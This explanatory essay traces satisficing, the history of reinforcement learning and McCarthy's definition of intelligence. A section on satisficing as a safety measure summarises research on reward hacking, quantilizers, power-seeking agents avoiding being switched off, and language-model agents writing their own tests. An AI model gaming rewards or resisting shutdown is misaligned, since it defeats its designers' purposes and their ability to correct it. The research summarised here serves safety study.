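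Researchers who build satisficing programs measure performance separately from the observer's and the agent's points of view. *Regret* is the total amount by which an agent's rewards fall short of what the best option would have yielded. The agent cannot calculate this, because it does not know the best option. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) therefore also defines *subjective regret*, the total amount by which rewards fall short of the agent's own aspiration level. Suppose the best option yields 0.8 on average, the agent aspires to 0.6, and it settles on an option that yields 0.7. After 100 choices its regret is 10 and its subjective regret is −10, because its rewards are below those of the best option but above its aspiration level. If the agent had aspired to 0.75, only the best option would have satisfied it, so settling on a satisfactory option would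 also have maximized its reward.

### Programs with aspiration levels

The rule behind these programs, Risk-sensitive Satisficing, gives each option i the value

(nᵢ/N)(Eᵢ − S)

where nᵢ is the number of times the agent has tried the option, N is the number of all trials so far, Eᵢ is the option's average reward and S is the aspiration level. The agent picks the option with the highest value. Say it has tried option A eight times, for an average of 0.5, and option B twice, for an average of 0.4. If it aspires to 0.6, A is worth −0.08 and B −0.04, so it picks B, although B has paid less. As long as everything falls short, familiar options look worst and the agent keeps exploring. If it aspires to 0.45, A is worth 0.04 and B −0.01, so it stays with A.

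*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) finds that an agent keeps exploring when its aspiration level is too high. Ashby's homeostat would likewise have kept changing its wiring if no wiring could satisfy its bounds. Simon's remedy was to let the aspiration level fall, and the paper examines a version of satisficing in which the agent adjusts the level based on what it observes. It also argues that satisficing is more than an approximation to optimizing that takes less computation, because reaching the acceptable range changes how the agent behaves, whereas a maximizer has no such threshold.

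Satisficing can also shorten learning. *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam and Gummadi, 2024) presents an agent that gives up on the best behavior when learning it would require too much information about the environment. The idea comes from lossy compression, which shrinks a file by dropping detail the user can do without. Earlier agents of this kind had to plan with a model of their surroundings, which made them hard to combine with large neural networks. This agent instead tracks its uncertainty about the long-run reward from the best behavior. When the best behavior was feasible to learn, the agent found it more efficiently than a comparable agent without the compression. Arumugam and Gummadi describe their experiments as simple, so it is unclear how well the method works on harder problems.

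### Satisficing as a safety measure

Some researchers want artificial agents to satisfice because this could reduce reward hacking, a reason Simon did not have. In reward hacking, an agent gets a high score in a way that defeats the designer's purpose, which can happen because the score rarely captures everything the designer wants. An agent that needs only a decent score has less reason to look for such tricks than one that maximizes its score.

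An aspiration level alone is weak protection against drastic plans. A satisficer doesn't prefer moderate plans to drastic ones, so it will carry out a drastic plan if that is the first one it finds that reaches the level. How the agent handles uncertainty also matters. An agent told to obtain 100 cups and make as sure as possible that it has them is maximizing a probability, and it can always count the cups again to be more certain.

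Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposed adding chance. A quantilizer starts from a distribution P of actions that people trust, such as what a human would do in the same position. It ranks these actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a definition in closed form. Leaving aside ties at the cutoff, the probability of choosing action x is

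Q(x) = P(x)/q if x is above the cutoff, and 0 if it is below.

A quantilizer ranks actions from a trusted distribution P by score and picks at random, weighted by P, from the top fraction q. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under P. Suppose one in 10,000 of the trusted actions is disastrous but has the highest score. A maximizer always chooses it, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it 1% of the time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with a single rotten one.

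A 1 percent risk of disaster is still high for an agent that acts often. If the risk were the same and independent for each choice, 100 choices would carry a chance of about 63 percent of at least one disaster. A larger q lowers the risk but brings the agent closer to merely imitating P. *Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how a related agent could set its own threshold without a designer supplying it. Simon's seller faced a similar problem in setting an acceptance price.

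*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that an agent can tend to seek power, in the sense of keeping its options open, even if it does not maximize. It is enough that changing the agent's goal changes what it steers toward. Suppose an agent has five possible final outcomes, one of which is being switched off, and its designer marks one outcome as satisfactory. For four of the designer's five possible choices, the agent has to avoid being switched off, whether it maximizes or satisfices. This count treats all goals as equally likely, though, and designers do not pick goals at random.

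*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) returns to Simon's idea of separate levels for separate values. Its agent receives a set of acceptable totals, for example for cups delivered and electricity used, and acts so that the expected totals fall inside the set, without ever combining them into one score. If there are several ways to do this, it chooses among them by further criteria, which can include safety. Only the expected total has to be acceptable, so unless the further criteria ruled it out, an agent asked for between four and six cups could toss a coin between a plan that delivers two and a plan that delivers eight. The expected total would be five, but neither plan would deliver an acceptable number of cups.

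*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect weaker optimization to prevent enough harm to justify the loss of capability, because an agent that optimizes less strongly plans and acts less well at everything, including harmless tasks. It is more favorable to limiting how far ahead an agent is trained to optimize. Farquhar and colleagues trained language-model agents on the immediate results of each step and an overseer's approval of it, never on what happened later. The agents still aimed for the highest score at each step, but they had no incentive to set up a trick several steps in advance. In a programming task where they wrote the tests for their own code, the method avoided such multi-step reward hacking.

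## Goal-seeking adaptive elements and the origins of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run. Unlike Simon's house seller, who takes the first acceptable offer, it does not settle for a result that is good enough. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who did much to found the field, started from a theory that individual nerve cells seek pleasure. By then, psychologists and engineers had been studying learning from reward for decades.

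### Learning from consequences

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever. A cat would scratch around until it made the right movement by accident, and over repeated trials it escaped faster. According to Thorndike's *law of effect*, a response that brings satisfaction in some situation becomes more likely when the situation recurs, and one that brings discomfort becomes less likely. The law does not require the cat to have any idea of the goal it is working toward.

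Alan Turing described a machine that learns by trial and error in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. The machine starts with an incomplete table of rules. When it meets a situation the table doesn't cover, it picks an action at random and enters it tentatively. A "pain" signal cancels all the tentative entries, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. The report stayed unpublished for about twenty years, so probably few of the researchers who came next knew of it.

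Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built a learning machine in 1951 that simulated a rat in a maze. It had about 40 units. A reward made the connections that had just carried a signal more likely to carry one again. Ten years later, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky called the main difficulty with such machines the *credit-assignment problem*. A chess program may make 40 moves before it wins, and if it strengthens all 40, it strengthens its blunders too. Turing's machine would have the same fault, because one pain signal cancels the good tentative entries along with the bad ones.

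Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers's program BOXES (1968) learned by trial and error to balance a pole on a cart. It divided the possible states of the cart and pole into "boxes". For each box, it recorded how long the pole had stayed up after a push to the left and after a push to the right, and it favored the push that had kept it up longer. The University of New South Wales page *BOXES* counts the program among the first examples of reinforcement learning.

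In 1973 Bernard Widrow, Narendra Gupta and Sidhartha Maitra called this "learning with a critic". A critic judges how well the learner did but, unlike a teacher, doesn't supply the right answer. Their blackjack program treated all its decisions in a hand as correct if it won and as wrong if it lost. Good decisions led to wins more often than bad ones did, so the program improved over many hands, but it learned slowly because each hand gave it little information about any one decision.

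### Klopf's hedonistic neuron

A. Harry Klopf, a researcher at an Air Force laboratory in Massachusetts, thought that cyberneticists were wrong about the aim of life. In *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* (Klopf, 1972), he defined *heterostasis* as the condition in which some internal quantity is as high as possible, and a *heterostat* as a system that uses feedback to move toward that condition. The highest possible value changes with the surroundings, so a heterostat may never settle down or even reach the maximum.

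Klopf argued directly against Ashby, who had suggested that most or all normal adult behavior aims at homeostasis. Klopf agreed that animals work hard to stay warm and fed, but he considered this a subgoal. He thought nervous systems are built so that homeostasis is necessary but not sufficient for heterostasis.

Klopf extended goal-seeking from animals to neurons through an analogy between societies and brains. Both consist of many similar units that exchange signals, and both can recover after losing many of them. If they work alike, a neuron corresponds to a person. Aristotle held that people aim at happiness, so perhaps a neuron aims at something like pleasure. Klopf admitted that this reasoning was less than rigorous, but he pursued the idea because it seemed to explain experiments on neurons and on conditioning.

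For a neuron, he identified pleasure with depolarization, a change in the voltage across its membrane that brings it closer to firing. Pain was hyperpolarization, a change in the opposite direction. The quantity to maximize over any period is

μ = D − H

where D is the amount of depolarization and H the amount of hyperpolarization. The neuron fires when its weighted inputs reach a threshold θ:

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ ≥ θ

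Here fᵢ is the rate of signals arriving at synapse i, the junction with another cell, and wᵢ is the strength of that synapse. The strength is positive if the synapse excites the neuron and negative if it inhibits it. Learning consists of changing these strengths:

1. When the neuron fires, every synapse whose activity contributed to the decision to fire becomes *eligible* for change.
2. If more excitation follows, the eligible excitatory synapses become stronger.
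3. If inhibition follows, the eligible inhibitory synapses become stronger.

Suppose a neuron fires while an excitatory synapse from the eye is active. The firing moves a hand toward food, and the food leads to more excitation. Under the law of effect, applied here to a single cell, the synapse becomes stronger, so the neuron is more likely to fire the next time it receives that signal.

The rules need a delay because the effects of firing take time to return to the neuron. Klopf set the best delay at about 400 milliseconds, with no effect if the two events coincide or are more than a few seconds apart. These figures come from conditioning experiments on whole animals, and he assumed that they also apply to single neurons.

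A neuron could raise μ more easily by setting all its excitatory synapses to full strength and all its inhibitory ones to zero, regardless of what its firing caused. Klopf excluded this shortcut, which resembles reward hacking, because it gives no basis for learning or survival.

Klopf also claimed that families, cities and nations are heterostats because their parts are. This does not follow, since fishermen who each try to catch as much as possible can empty a lake and leave everyone with less. He developed his theory of the neuron further in his book *The Hedonistic Neuron* (1982).

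### What Barto and Sutton kept

In 1977 the Air Force began funding a project at the University of Massachusetts to find out whether goal-seeking components could be used to build intelligent machines. Barto and Sutton wrote the final report, *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (1981). They were indebted to Klopf, whom they thanked for bringing them "a set of ideas so rich in possibilities". Klopf was also the Air Force's project engineer, which gave them a reason to speak well of his theory, but they replaced much of its mechanism.

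They kept the aim of maximizing, the idea that a component should learn from the effects of its own output, and eligibility. They called their components "adaptive elements" and did not claim that real neurons work the same way.

The use of excitation itself as reward was the first part of Klopf's theory to be abandoned. If an element happens to receive slightly more excitation than inhibition after it fires, its excitatory connections become stronger. The same signals then excite it more, which strengthens the connections again. If each firing raises the average input by a tenth of its present value, an input of 1 grows to 117 after 50 firings. The connections eventually reach their limits, and the element has learned nothing about its surroundings. The ordinary operation of Klopf's rules thus reintroduced the shortcut he had excluded.

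Barto and Sutton solved this by rewarding a rise in input above its recent average, so a high but steady input earns no reward. This also fits animal behavior better, since the end of a punishment acts as a reward even though nothing pleasant has arrived.

Barto and Sutton also dropped the theory's zerosetting rule, which prevented a synapse from becoming stronger if it was active again during the waiting period. The rule was meant to stop repetition from acting as reward. But most neurons probably fire more often than every 400 milliseconds, so their synapses would rarely be strengthened. Experiments also showed that animals learn an action faster the sooner the reward follows it, with no dip at short delays. Barto and Sutton therefore used an *eligibility trace* that is largest just after a connection has been active and then fades.

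Klopf also wanted any input to be able to serve as a reward. This causes a conflict when an element ought to stay silent, because rewarding its silence with excitation tends to make it fire. In simple tests, elements with a separate line for reward did better than the best heterostat. Barto and Sutton called this evidence hardly conclusive, because the tests did not call for the heterostat's special abilities.

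| | Klopf's neuron | Barto and Sutton's associative search element |
|---|---|---|
| What acts as reward | Excitation from any source | A rise in a separate payoff signal |
| When a connection changes most readily | About 400 milliseconds after it was active | Right after it was active |
| A connection is active again while waiting | It does not change | It can still change |
| What the model describes | Real neurons | Abstract components |

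The rule for the element in the right-hand column is

change in wᵢ = c × [z(t) − z(t−1)] × eᵢ

where z is the payoff, c sets the speed of learning, and eᵢ is the eligibility trace, a fading record of how far input i and the element's output were active together. If payoff rises after the element has acted on some input, it becomes more likely to act that way on the same input.

This rule fails in some situations. Suppose payoff will fall by 3 if the element stays silent and by 1 if it fires. Firing is the better choice, but each time the element fires, the rule makes it less likely to fire again, because payoff has fallen. The element can correct for this by predicting the change in payoff. If it has learned to expect a fall of 2, then a fall of 1 counts as a reward of 1, and a fall of 3 as a punishment of 1.

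A harder problem arises when an action affects which situation comes next. The only way to a high payoff may lead through a period of low payoff. Barto and Sutton therefore changed what the element was supposed to maximize. Their new measure adds the payoff received so far to the payoff still expected:

U(t) = [z(0) + … + z(t)] + E[z(t+1) + z(t+2) + …]

Nobody can observe the second part, so the element replaces it with a learned prediction, p. The reward for an action is then the payoff received plus any change in p. When a hungry animal sees food in the distance, it has received no payoff yet, but its prediction rises, and that rise rewards the action that brought the food into view. In the report, Barto and Sutton described this rule as still under investigation.

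### Why an evaluation is less informative than an error

A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 has an error of 3 degrees, and the sign of the error determines the correction, which is to heat. Now replace the error with a score:

score = −(T − 20)²

At 17 degrees the score is −9. A controller that receives only this number, and does not know the formula, cannot work out whether to heat or cool, so it has to try one. If it heats the room to 18 degrees, the score rises to −4, so heating was the right choice. If it cools the room to 16, the score falls to −16.

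The controller may also be unable to recognize success. At 20 degrees the score is 0, but unless someone has specified that 0 is the best possible score, the controller has to try 19 and 21 as well. Barto and Sutton used this to distinguish error correction, in which a learner can recognize its target as soon as it finds it, from *extremum search*, the search for a highest or lowest value. In extremum search, the learner can identify the best outcome only by comparing it with all the others.

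The homeostat could detect a good wiring and stop there, although its relays gave no indication of which wiring to try next. Barto and Sutton therefore classed it with the error-correcting machines.

An error signal also requires more knowledge from whoever supplies it. A teacher must know the right answer to say that an answer is 3 too low, but a critic can judge an answer without knowing a better one. Barto and Sutton thought that researchers had confused the two cases because of the perceptron, an early learning element that chooses between two answers. Its only feedback is "right" or "wrong", which resembles a critic's judgment. However, "wrong" identifies the right answer when there are only two possible answers, while it leaves nine possibilities when there are ten.

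A learner can make progress without knowing which direction to go, as bacteria show. *Escherichia coli* swims in a straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising. This requires only a brief memory of the recent concentration, yet it brings the bacterium to the nearby places where the chemical is most concentrated. The computer scientist Oliver Selfridge called this method "run and twiddle", in which a learner keeps going while things improve and otherwise tries something else.

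Barto and Sutton agreed with Klopf that maximizing is logically more basic than holding steady. A machine that can maximize any score can also control temperature if its designer uses the score above, though less efficiently than a thermostat. A thermostat cannot find the unknown temperature at which a plant grows fastest. But they did not think this settled what animals do. A bacterium that climbs toward food may be doing so to keep its intake of nutrients within limits. Maximizing would then serve equilibrium, whereas Klopf thought equilibrium served maximizing.

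Learning is much harder when the critic rarely gives feedback. If reward comes only at the end of a chess game, a learner that improves by small steps gets no signal about which steps help. Barto and Sutton proposed that the learner generate its own intermediate feedback. If certain situations tend to come before a reward, the learner can come to treat reaching them as progress.

### Balancing a pole

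Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, tested this on the task that Michie and Chambers had used. A cart with a pole hinged to its top moves along a short track, and at every step the controller pushes the cart left or right with the same force. When the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from the vertical or the cart reaches the end of the track, the attempt ends and the learner receives a reward of −1. The reward at every other step is 0, so it does not distinguish a steady pole from one about to fall. Barto and his colleagues argued that a component inside a learning network faces a problem at least as difficult as this.

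Four numbers describe the state of the system. The researchers divided each into ranges:

| Variable | Number of ranges |
|---|---|
| Position of the cart | 3 |
| Speed of the cart | 3 |
| Angle of the pole | 6 |
| Speed at which the pole is turning | 3 |

This gives 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 = 162 boxes. The learner has one input xᵢ for each box, which is 1 if the system is in that box and 0 otherwise. At the start, the learner has no information about which boxes are next to each other or which are dangerous.

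One of the two elements, the associative search element, chooses the push. Each box has a weight wᵢ, and the push y is

y = +1 (right) if w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆₂x₁₆₂ + noise ≥ 0, and −1 (left) otherwise.

The noise is a small random number, which makes the element try both pushes while its weights are near zero. After each step the weights and traces change as follows:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α r̂ eᵢ

eᵢ ← δeᵢ + (1 − δ) y xᵢ

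The trace eᵢ records which way the element pushed in box i and how long ago. The number r̂ is an improved reward, which comes from the other element, the adaptive critic. The critic has its own weight vᵢ for each box, and this weight is its prediction p of how soon failure will come from there. A prediction near 0 means that failure is far off. The improved reward is

r̂ = r + γ p(now) − p(one step ago)

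where r is the actual reward and γ is slightly less than 1, so that more distant failures count for less. The critic uses r̂ to correct its own predictions as well:

vᵢ ← vᵢ + β r̂ x̄ᵢ

where x̄ᵢ is a trace of how recently the system was in box i. If γ were 1, r̂ would be the reward plus the change in the prediction, which is in essence the rule that Barto and Sutton had been investigating two years before.

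For a simple numerical example of one update, let α = 10, β = 0.5, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.9. In box A the pole leans to the right, but the element mistakenly pushes the cart to the left instead of moving it under the pole. The system passes into box B, where the pole leans further. The critic's predictions are −0.2 for A and −0.6 for B, and its trace for A is 0.2.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
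|---|---|---|
| Trace of the push in A | 0.1 × (−1) | −0.1 |
| Improved reward r̂ | 0 + 0.95 × (−0.6) − (−0.2) | −0.37 |
| Change in the push weight for A | 10 × (−0.37) × (−0.1) | +0.37 |
| Change in the critic's prediction for A | 0.5 × (−0.37) × 0.2 | −0.037 |

The weight for A rises, so the element is more likely to push right when it next enters that box. It learns this while the pole is still up and the actual reward is still 0. The critic's prediction for A also falls slightly, from −0.2 to −0.237. The next time the system enters A from an earlier box, the critic will assign part of the blame to that box.

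Suppose the pole falls on the next step. After a failure there is no box to predict from, so the new prediction is 0 and r̂ = −1 + 0 − (−0.6) = −0.4. This is smaller than the full penalty of −1 because the critic had already predicted −0.6. The trace for A has faded from −0.1 to −0.09, so the push in A gets a further correction of 10 × (−0.4) × (−0.09) = 0.36.

Without the critic, the system would have to assign blame using the traces alone. Hu and Fellman (1994) explain that the effect of a reward on a box's weight shrinks exponentially with the time since the system was last in that box. With δ = 0.9, a push made 50 steps before the fall keeps only about half a percent of its original trace. Over many attempts, the critic lowers its predictions box by box, working back from the fall, so a serious mistake can be followed immediately by a low prediction even if the fall comes much later.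 This is a partial answer to Minsky's credit-assignment problem.

Barto and colleagues simulated the two elements and their own version of BOXES over repeated runs of up to 100 attempts each. On average, the two elements learned to keep the pole up for much longer than BOXES did. One reason is that BOXES revised its records only when the pole fell, whereas the critic allowed learning at every step. The comparison is good evidence that the critic helps on this task, but weaker evidence of how well BOXES could do at its best. UNSW describes a later, simpler version that needs fewer attempts than the original. In UNSW's *BOXES Learning to Control a Pole and Cart*, a run succeeds when the pole stays up for 10,000 steps.

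People had also solved part of the problem by choosing the boxes. If all angles from 0 to 12 degrees fell in one box, the element could not treat a slight lean differently from a dangerous one. GPS had similarly depended on the objects and differences its programmers chose.

The arrangement later became known as actor–critic, the name its inventors use in *Looking Back on the Actor–Critic Architecture* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 2021). Barto (1995) credits the critic's learning rule to Sutton, who was then working on his dissertation. Sutton (1988) gave the name *temporal-difference* methods to rules that use a later prediction to correct an earlier one. He found the earliest well-known example in Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which compared its evaluations of successive positions and adjusted the earlier one. The critic's rule had a precedent more than ten years older than Klopf's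 theory, and Barto and Sutton already knew of Samuel's program in 1981. Chessprogramming wiki's *A. Harry Klopf* names both Klopf and Samuel as roots of the method.

### The second root, optimal control

Engineers had meanwhile been studying how to choose a whole series of actions so that the total result is the best possible. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman found a way to break this problem into single steps. Let V(s) be the largest total reward that anyone can expect starting from state s. Then

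V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. In words, the value of a state is the best available sum of the immediate reward and the value of what comes next. *Dynamic programming* is the family of methods that solve this equation. Bellman also defined the *Markov decision process*, a problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. According to *History of Reinforcement learning (IRL part-2)* (2020), he was extending a nineteenth-century theory by Hamilton and Jacobi, and Ronald Howard added another method of solution in 1960.

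A rat is at a fork in a maze. The left path has 2 grams of food. The right path has none at first but leads to a chamber with 5 grams. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the left path is worth 2 and the right path is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the rat should go right. This calculation requires knowing the maze in advance.

*Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does without that knowledge. The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state and corrects it after every step:

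Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Let β be 0.5, and suppose the rat has learned that the left path is worth 2 but starts with estimates of 0 for the right path and the chamber. If it goes right three times, the estimates change like this:

| Run to the right | Estimate for going right at the fork | Estimate for the chamber |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.125 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 4.375 |

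The first run changes nothing at the fork, because the chamber's estimate is still 0 when the rat leaves it. The value then moves back one step, as blame did in the pole-balancer. After the third run, the right path looks better than the left. A rat that always chose the path with the higher estimate would never have learned this, because it would have gone left every time. The learner has to try actions that look worse, as the pole-balancer did because of its noise.

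Barto, Sutton and Watkins showed that an algorithm similar to the 1983 critic fits into Bellman's framework of dynamic programming. Dynamic programming needs an accurate model of the system, but the critic's rule learns from experience without one. In 1981 Barto and Sutton had already assumed that the next state depends only on the present state and action, the condition that defines a Markov decision process. But they had arrived at the critic through Klopf's work and theories of animal learning, and worked out its connection with dynamic programming later.

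Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) then presented reinforcement learning to control engineers at the American Control Conference, and their paper came out in an engineering magazine in 1992. They described it as a simple, "direct" approach to adaptive optimal control. A direct method adjusts the choice of actions from experience, while an indirect method first estimates how the system behaves and then calculates what to do. They also distinguished tracking from optimization. In tracking, the controller has to match a given value or path, as a thermostat or a target-seeking torpedo does. In optimization, it has to maximize or minimize some measure of performance, and nobody needs to know beforehand what behavior will achieve that.

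Sutton and colleagues could cite proofs that Q-learning finds the best actions in Markov decision problems whose probabilities are unknown. These proofs assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every state. They do not cover the pole-balancer's 162 boxes, because each box contains many states, and the same push can have different results depending on which of those states the system is in. Barto notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that in practice it usually matters more that a system keeps improving than that it ever becomes optimal. Klopf similarly described a heterostat as moving toward a maximum that it may never reach.

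Sutton and Barto dedicated their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* to Klopf's memory (Sutton and Barto, 2016, draft of the second edition). In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery named them recipients of its 2024 Turing Award for their work on reinforcement learning. Developers now also use the method to train language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, reported in 2025 that it had trained its R1 model partly by rewarding correct final answers to mathematical problems, without specifying the steps for reaching them.

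## McCarthy's definition and the definitions around it

GPS works on whatever expression someone gives it, and the pole-balancer learns whatever behavior is rewarded. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), a page of questions and answers for laymen, gives a definition that fits both: "Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world."

The wording is older than 2007. The 4 April 2000 version of *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* contains the same sentence. It also identifies the most commonly used textbook "in 1997", so McCarthy probably drafted the page in the late 1990s. By then he had worked on AI for more than forty years, and the sentence came too late to guide the field's first programs.

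McCarthy did not regard his definition of intelligence as finished. He answered "Not yet" to the next question on the page, which was whether there is a solid definition that doesn't depend on human intelligence. Nobody could say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. He also denied that "Is this machine intelligent or not?" has a yes-or-no answer, because intelligence involves many mechanisms and researchers understood only some of them. He thought a program that performs a task impressively using only the understood mechanisms should be called "somewhat intelligent".

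A loose definition of intelligence may not have troubled McCarthy much. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he pointed out that Hillary and Tenzing certainly climbed Mount Everest in 1953, even though for many rocks there is no fact about whether they belong to the mountain. He thought it was a waste of time to look for a precise definition of an inherently approximate concept. He didn't say in that paper that intelligence is such a concept, but his answers about intelligence fit that view.

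### What "computational part" leaves out

Achieving a goal also takes strength, tools and luck. A courier with a van delivers more parcels than an equally clever one with a bicycle, and either may meet an unexpected traffic jam. McCarthy's phrase excludes these factors and covers only the processing of information.

An experimenter could try to isolate the computational part by giving different programs the same body and averaging over many trials. Suppose program A delivers 90 of 100 parcels on time with a van and 60 with a bicycle, while program B delivers 80 and 50. The van adds 30 parcels for either program, and A's better planning adds 10 with either vehicle. But if B knew the footpaths and delivered 75 by bicycle, A would be better with the van and B with the bicycle, so there would be no single answer to how much the computational part contributes. A courier's map application causes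 another difficulty because it is a tool that computes.

The definition also leaves out how much computation a system uses, though McCarthy cared about this. He complained that chess programs substituted large amounts of computation for understanding. If a computer needs far more computation than a person to do equally well, he thought, its designers don't understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. The Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod had called chess the fruit fly of AI, and McCarthy replied that the field was behaving like geneticists who bred fruit flies for racing. But a program that wins by examining 200 million positions a second still achieves its goal by computing, so McCarthy's objection relies on a standard of efficiency that his definition doesn't include.

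### What "in the world" adds

McCarthy distinguished two kinds of situation in which a system may have to act. In a *bounded* situation, a person has already decided which facts matter, as when an astronomer calculates a comet's path from gravity and ignores the gas escaping from the comet. In what he called the *common sense informatic situation*, the known facts are incomplete and nobody has decided in advance which facts may be relevant.

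McCarthy's example is an exam question that asks how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and bottom. But a student could also drop the barometer and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, lower it on a string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the height. To grade these answers, a teacher needs to know about falling bodies, shadows and janitors, and no one could have listed all that knowledge beforehand.

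GPS was too narrow by this standard, because its designers treated general problem solving as turning one expression into another with a permitted set of transformations. The medical program MYCIN, built in 1974, had a similar limit. It diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood better than medical students or practicing doctors, but it had information only about things like bacteria, symptoms and treatments. It had none about patients, hospitals or death, so its users had to supply the common sense.

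McCarthy's definition does not specify which goals count or how many a system must be able to achieve. A program that can reach one goal in any circumstances and a program that can reach a thousand goals in a few circumstances both have some ability to achieve goals, but the definition provides no way to compare them. Legg and Hutter later proposed a formula for such comparisons. The definition also assumes that a system has goals. In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020), Richard Sutton asked what it means for a system to have them.

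### McCarthy's earlier papers

In their 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. This central claim did not mention goals. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, an article with the same title as McCarthy's page, treats this conjecture as the field's original definition. The conjecture sets a research program but doesn't specify the features of intelligence.

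McCarthy's *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956) was more specific about problems. It called a problem well defined if there is a test that can confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps. Solving the problem then means running the test backward: given a function f and a wanted result n, find an x such that

f(x) = n.

If f multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1 and n is 91, a solution is 7 and 13. A machine can always try one candidate after another, but the search may take far too long. In his proposal for an intelligence amplifier, in the same volume, Ashby likewise treats problem solving as a search for something that passes a test.

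Three years later, in *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy explained why trying out arbitrary behaviors would not produce human intelligence, citing his own 1956 paper as one version of that approach. Interesting behaviors are extremely rare among all possible ones. Worse, a small, useful change in behavior usually has no simple counterpart in the machine's wiring or code. He compared this to storing an animal's inheritance as a set of blueprints, in which a random change would usually produce a wart or parts that fail to meet.

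He proposed a program called the *advice taker*, which people would instruct by telling it facts. In his example, it sits at a desk at home and has to get to the airport. The goal is a sentence:

want(at(I, airport))

Other sentences state that the desk and the car are at home, that one can walk around the home, and that one can drive within the county. From 17 such premises, the program should deduce that walking to the car and then driving will get it to the airport. A last rule turns the deduction into action. If doing y and then z leads to its goal, the program does y, which here means walking to the car.

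The advice taker separates goals from ability more sharply than GPS does. Someone could give it a new destination by changing one sentence, and most of its ability would be in facts that serve many goals. But it was only a proposal, and the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel told McCarthy that his paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". Bar-Hillel objected, for example, to the premise that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. If "at" means "right next to", this premise would imply that everything in a chain of neighbors is next to everything else in it. McCarthy had also hoped that people could tell the program how to search as well as what was true. Almost forty years later, he admitted that neither he nor anyone else had made a start on this.

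In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes divided intelligence into two parts. The *epistemological* part is a representation of the world from which solutions follow, and the *heuristic* part is the mechanism that finds them. In the airport example, the epistemological part consists of the facts about cars and counties, and the heuristic part is whatever picks 17 useful premises out of everything the program knows. McCarthy and Hayes wrote that an intelligent entity performs such tasks "as its goals demand and its physical abilities permit". This wording separated intelligence from the choice of goals and from physical ability about thirty years before McCarthy's definition did.

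### General intelligent action and the knowledge level

Newell and Simon, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), came close to McCarthy's wording before he published it. They wrote that "we measure the intelligence of a system by its ability to achieve stated ends" despite the variations and difficulties of its task environment. McCarthy knew their work, but he credits no one for the definition on his page. He may have borrowed the idea or restated what he and Hayes had written earlier.

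Their lecture also stated the *physical symbol system hypothesis*, which holds that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for "general intelligent action". Newell and Simon used that term for behavior with the same scope as human action, which suits the system's own ends and adapts to the demands of the environment in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. A *physical symbol system* is a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into expressions that it can create, modify, copy and destroy. An expression *designates* an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system can also *interpret* some expressions, which means carrying out the processes they designate.

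They presented the hypothesis as an empirical one that could turn out false, but it is hard to test. No number of failed programs can refute the claim of sufficiency, since someone may yet organize the symbols better. The claim of necessity depends on what counts as a symbol. The Sokoban network described earlier contains patterns that stand for future moves and guide its behavior. These patterns meet the condition for designation, although nobody built symbols into the network. If such patterns count as symbols, the hypothesis is easier to defend but gives an engineer less guidance on how to build an intelligent machine.

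Newell later described agents without referring to their symbols. In *The Knowledge Level*, his 1980 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, he argued that an observer can often predict an agent's behavior from its goals and knowledge alone. Such predictions use his *principle of rationality*: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Someone who knows that a traveler wants to reach the airport and has a car outside can predict the drive without a theory of the traveler's brain. Newell admitted that the principle is incomplete. It does not determine what the traveler will do if a taxi would work as well, or if the traveler also wants to stay home. McCarthy called this description the "logic level" and noted that he had proposed it too, in 1979.

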